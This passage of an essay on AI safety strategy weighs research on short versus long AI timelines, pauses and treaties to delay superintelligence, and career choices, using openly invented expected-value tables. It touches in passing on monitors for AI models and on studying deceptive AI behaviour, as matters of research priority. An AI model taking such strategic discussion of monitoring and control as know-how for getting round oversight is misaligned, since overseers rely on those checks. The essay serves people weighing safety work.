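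Charbel-Raphaël, another reader, thought short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Such research takes time away from monitoring, current models and policy, and if today's theories are misguided, they could entrench bad ideas in the AIs that inherit them. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who like theory will welcome an argument that it still matters. The tenfold figure is a guess, but a cut of roughly that size is plausible. Nesov's argument shows that slow research has some value in a short-timeline world, but not that it is a good use of 2027 for someone who could do faster work. The argument also favours clarifying a theory's basic questions over working out its details.

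### Work that changes the date

Work to delay AI is different because it can turn a short timeline into a longer one. A reader of Ord's essay on broad timelines argued that the field does too much alignment research relative to work on lengthening timelines. The reader reasoned that shorter timelines make it less likely that anyone will solve alignment in time, which makes alignment work less compelling by comparison, though tractability matters too. This argument is very close to the doomed-worlds objection, but it leads people to try to lengthen timelines instead of preparing for a long one and hoping it happens.

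In the earlier example, the short-timeline world has a 10% chance of survival and the long-timeline world has a 60% chance. Work that shifts one percentage point of probability from the short timeline to the long one raises the overall chance of survival by half a point. If the short-timeline world had a 50% chance instead, the same shift would add only a tenth of a point. Delay is therefore more valuable when survival in the short-timeline world is less likely, whereas alignment research can lose value as a world's chance of survival falls.

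A world that reaches 2035 because of a treaty would differ somewhat from one in which AI was always going to take that long, though. A treaty wouldn't change how easily AI can improve itself, so takeoff could still be very fast once the treaty ended. Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, acknowledges that a moratorium could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race. If the delayed world has a 30% chance of survival rather than 60%, moving a point of probability there adds 0.2 points to the overall chance of survival, which is still a lot for anyone who thinks other work in the short-timeline world achieves nothing.

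### Could anyone win a delay?

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this path rather than predicting it, but thinks it is plausible enough to aim for. The two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance, then spend about a decade on alignment and on spreading power widely. AI development slows but is far from stopping, and according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans in the scenario would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

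Readers disagreed about whether the plan would work. One thought that controlling huge data centres wouldn't be enough, because researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and so wanted to restrict the spread of the ideas themselves. Another asked what would then stop the American and Chinese governments, which would both know the algorithm, from secretly running it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that restricting ideas would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, though he was open to it if the political will appeared. One person who worked on the scenario would prefer to restrict the supply of computing power heavily, so that algorithms also improve more slowly. They think this would often gain 15 to 30 years.

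None of this is evidence that governments will agree to anything. But Ord makes the reasonable point that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. He suggests trying chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power.

Shorter delays look more achievable. In an online exchange about Anthropic, Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence in both numbers, that at a moderately competent company that takes the risk somewhat seriously, the risk would be about 40% with a token effort and 20% with a well-timed one-year pause. He meant a year's worth of resources, so devoting half the staff and computing power to safety for two years would also count. On these figures, even a twenty-year pause that eliminated the risk would achieve only twice the reduction of the one-year pause. Campaigning for the long pause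 is then better only if it raises the chance of getting that pause by at least half as much as a similar campaign would raise the chance of the short one, which Greenblatt thinks is much easier to get.

But he gave only about a 5% chance that alignment is hard enough to need a pause of 10 to 30 years. Someone who thinks the short-timeline world is doomed because alignment will take decades can't rely on his figures, since on that view one extra year would do almost nothing. Such a pessimist has more reason than anyone to want a delay, but only the long pause would help, and governments and companies are least likely to accept that kind.

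### A year now or a year later

The timing of a delay also matters. A participant in a 2023 discussion thought that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the eventual danger only about half a year closer, because investment, chip production and training new staff all take time, and faster progress now uses up some of the easy improvements. By the same reasoning, a one-year slowdown today gains a year now but loses half a year later, when progress catches up. If a year close to the danger is worth twice as much as a year now, the gain and the loss cancel out. The participant thought later time was significantly more valuable, because safety research gets much more useful once there are more dangerous systems to study and people take the risk more seriously. Even so, they thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

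Someone from the research group AI Impacts replied that its preliminary data on AI and other technologies suggested that a large advance doesn't affect how fast a technology improves afterwards. If so, progress wouldn't catch up after an early slowdown and cancel the benefit. This is weak evidence because the group had done no rigorous statistics, but the original guess of half a year is also weak evidence.

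*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* applies similar reasoning to a company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and can pause only briefly. By default, the company should stop scaling up its AI's general abilities when the AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. Pausing later lets the AI speed up safety work more and gives researchers more powerful systems to study. The *Distillation* notes that this seems to assume relatively little risk before that point, given good control techniques. AISI's findings on monitoring make that assumption harder to accept, and the roadmap recommends pausing earlier in some cases, such as when the company has an unusually large lead.

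The best time to prepare a pause is earlier than the best time to start it. A fast takeoff could leave only weeks between an AI useful enough to justify waiting for it and one too dangerous to run, which is too little time to negotiate an agreement or build ways of verifying it. Someone who believes a pause would be most valuable late in AI development can therefore have good reason to spend 2027 preparing one without wanting it to start that January.

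### Does work for one timeline help on another?

A lot of work is useful on several timelines, not just the one it targets. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer pretty well to longer ones in most areas, and thinks work aimed at longer timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones in practice. This makes some sense. A monitor built for the models of 2027 may need rebuilding for those of 2035, but its designers will have learned what goes wrong. A half-finished ten-year project may be no use in 2027.

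Suppose a short timeline has a 30% probability and a longer one 70%, and that a project aimed at either would add 10 units of value if its own timeline turns out to be real. The short-timeline project keeps 70% of its value on the longer timeline, while the long-timeline project keeps 10% of its value on the short one. (All these numbers are invented.) Then the expected values are:

**short-timeline project: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9**

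**long-timeline project: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3**

The short-timeline project scores higher, although its timeline is less than half as likely. But if the short-timeline world is doomed for both projects, the first term in each line disappears, and the long-timeline project scores higher, 7 to 4.9. Transfer makes work on short timelines a good hedge, but the objection still counts against that work unless almost all of its value carries over.

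Nobody has measured how much of the work aimed at short timelines would still be useful on longer ones. The amount surely varies by kind of work, and policy work may carry over less well than research. An argument written to persuade the Trump administration may be of little use with the next one. Delaney notes that people who expect this administration to be unusually unresponsive to calls for AI safety regulation may find policy work more viable on longer timelines.

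Some short-timeline work could also do harm if AI arrives later. A critic replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and others seem to use short timelines to justify racing. In the critic's account, they reason that powerful AI could come soon, so they should get to the front and do their best to make it safe, and then they push the frontier forward. Someone else objected that AI companies would behave this way whatever their justification, because their structure doesn't let them choose to slow down. The critic answered that employees still decide to work there, and that the same reasoning influences people who support or fund the companies in the hope of reducing risk.

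The harm the critic identifies can easily be larger than the benefit. Suppose the chance of survival is 10% in the short-timeline world and 60% in the later one, and the two timelines are equally likely. If a safety team's work raises the short-timeline world's chance by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 0.05 points overall. If the team's presence also helps its company move one percentage point of probability from the later world to the earlier one, the loss is 0.5 points, or ten times the gain. Greenblatt says people working on short timelines shouldn't neglect how their work could make things worse on longer ones, but he thinks these downsides are usually not a big deal. That is plausible for someone studying deceptive AI behaviour at a nonprofit, but much less so for someone whose work makes a leading model more capable.

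### Short-timeline work now, long-timeline work later

A reader of Delaney's essay proposed that people do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is still time. The reader's reasoning was that little is lost by delaying the work if timelines are long, but it has to happen now if they are short. Delaney similarly argues that starting with short timelines keeps options open, since it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones than the other way round.

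Faster research strengthens the case for waiting. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares AI projects to space probes. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040, because the later one would have better propulsion. Similarly, a large technical project that starts after AI has made engineering easy may overtake one that starts today. Its author resolved not to start a bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now. Jurkovic also recommends postponing engineering-heavy projects, but notes that they can be especially good for showing others that a research direction is worthwhile.

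This is good advice for work that people can speed up, but it fails for work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose that building the trust and institutions for an international agreement takes eight years, however many people help. Someone who starts in December 2026 finishes in December 2034, a year before AI arrives in the 2035 scenario. Someone who first waits to see whether AI arrives in 2027 starts in January 2028 and finishes in January 2036, just too late. If AI arrives in 2045, the wait does no harm. The reader's rule therefore works well for the long timeline but can make the work useless on the intermediate one, which many objectors recommend.

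Delaney mentions community building as work that nobody can rush at the end. The same can be true of collecting data. In reply to Nesov, one reader compared alignment to research on ageing, much of which consists of recording very slow processes. An AI could analyse such records in an afternoon, but only if somebody had started keeping them years before.

### Projects that take five years or more

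Ord once thought there wasn't time to write another book about the risks of AI. He now thinks he gave that reason too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and have people read it. Since he put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, the risk of being too late would reduce a book's expected value by only about a fifth.

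This loss is smaller than many people would expect. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and that a slow project with 10 or 100 times the impact would still be worth doing if it lost half its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. He also warns against choosing a project to avoid feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of work obsolete, because that feeling is a poor guide to whether the decision was right.

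The calculation leaves out what else the author could have done in the cases where the book is too late. Suppose the alternative is a quick project that helps on every timeline. If p is the chance that AI arrives before the book has any effect, and L is how much work counts in those early worlds compared with later ones, then the book has to be

**1 + pL / (1 − p)**

times as good as the quick project in the later worlds.

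| Chance that AI arrives first | Early worlds doomed (L = 0) | Work counts equally (L = 1) | Work counts three times as much (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord, March 2026) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 60% | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The first column assumes, as the doomed-worlds objection does, that extra work achieves nothing in the worlds where AI arrives early. Nothing is then lost by missing those worlds, and the author can compare the two projects as if AI were certain to arrive later. With Ord's probabilities the objection hardly matters, since a good book could easily be 1.75 times as valuable as a quick project. If the chance of early AI is 60%, which is closer to the latest forecasts, the objection matters a great deal. A book three times as valuable as the quick project is then clearly worth writing if the early worlds are doomed, but clearly not if work counts for three times as much in those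 worlds as in later ones.

Ord supports his case with projects that succeeded. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but they are little evidence of how likely one is to succeed, because people don't remember the fields and movements that failed to grow.

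Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches both alignment and human intelligence amplification, argues for even slower work. He thinks everyone dies if AGI comes within five years, because nobody will have solved alignment well enough by then. But he also thinks AGI is not very likely to come that soon, so he wants some people to work on things that would help if it comes in twenty or fifty years. He has in mind especially the many people who can't do anything useful on a five-year timeline and would otherwise just worry about it.

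He has another argument that doesn't depend on his pessimism. Suppose everyone agrees about timelines and is right. If each funder pays for whatever is at the top of the shared list, fast projects will get too much money and slow ones will get none. For example, let the first grant for fast projects be worth 10 units, the second 5, the third 3.3 and so on, while the first grant for a slow project is worth 2. Ten funders who each compare only the first grants will all pay for fast projects, even though the sixth to tenth of those grants are worth less than 2 units each. Funders could make this coordination mistake even if AGI were 80% likely to arrive within ten years. Whether they are making it now depends on how much slow work people already fund.

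### One researcher and three jobs

The same beliefs about timelines can lead a person to very different conclusions, depending on which jobs are open. Suppose a researcher with three job offers puts the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 at 60%, with 30% for 2035 and 10% for 2045. For each job and date, the table gives an invented estimate of how much a year of work would raise the chance of success, in chances per million, if that date were correct.

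| Job | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving monitors for current models | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Building support for a slowdown | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Theoretical research that takes eight years | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1.70 |

She should take the monitoring job. Suppose she then reads AISI's latest results and decides that nobody can make monitoring good enough by the end of 2027, so her work on it would achieve nothing in that world. The expected gain from the monitoring job falls to 0.35. She has accepted the doomed-worlds objection about monitoring, but she should still aim at 2027 by working on the slowdown. Theoretical research aimed at later dates becomes her best choice only if the slowdown job is unavailable or she would be bad at it.

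Nesov's argument could change the order again. If unfinished theory is worth a tenth as much in 2027 as it would be in 2035, matching Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold cut, its value in the 2027 column rises from 0 to 0.5. Its expected gain becomes 2.0, slightly more than the slowdown job's 1.95. These guesses are too rough for such a small difference to matter, so she would do better to choose between the two jobs by asking which one she would be good at.
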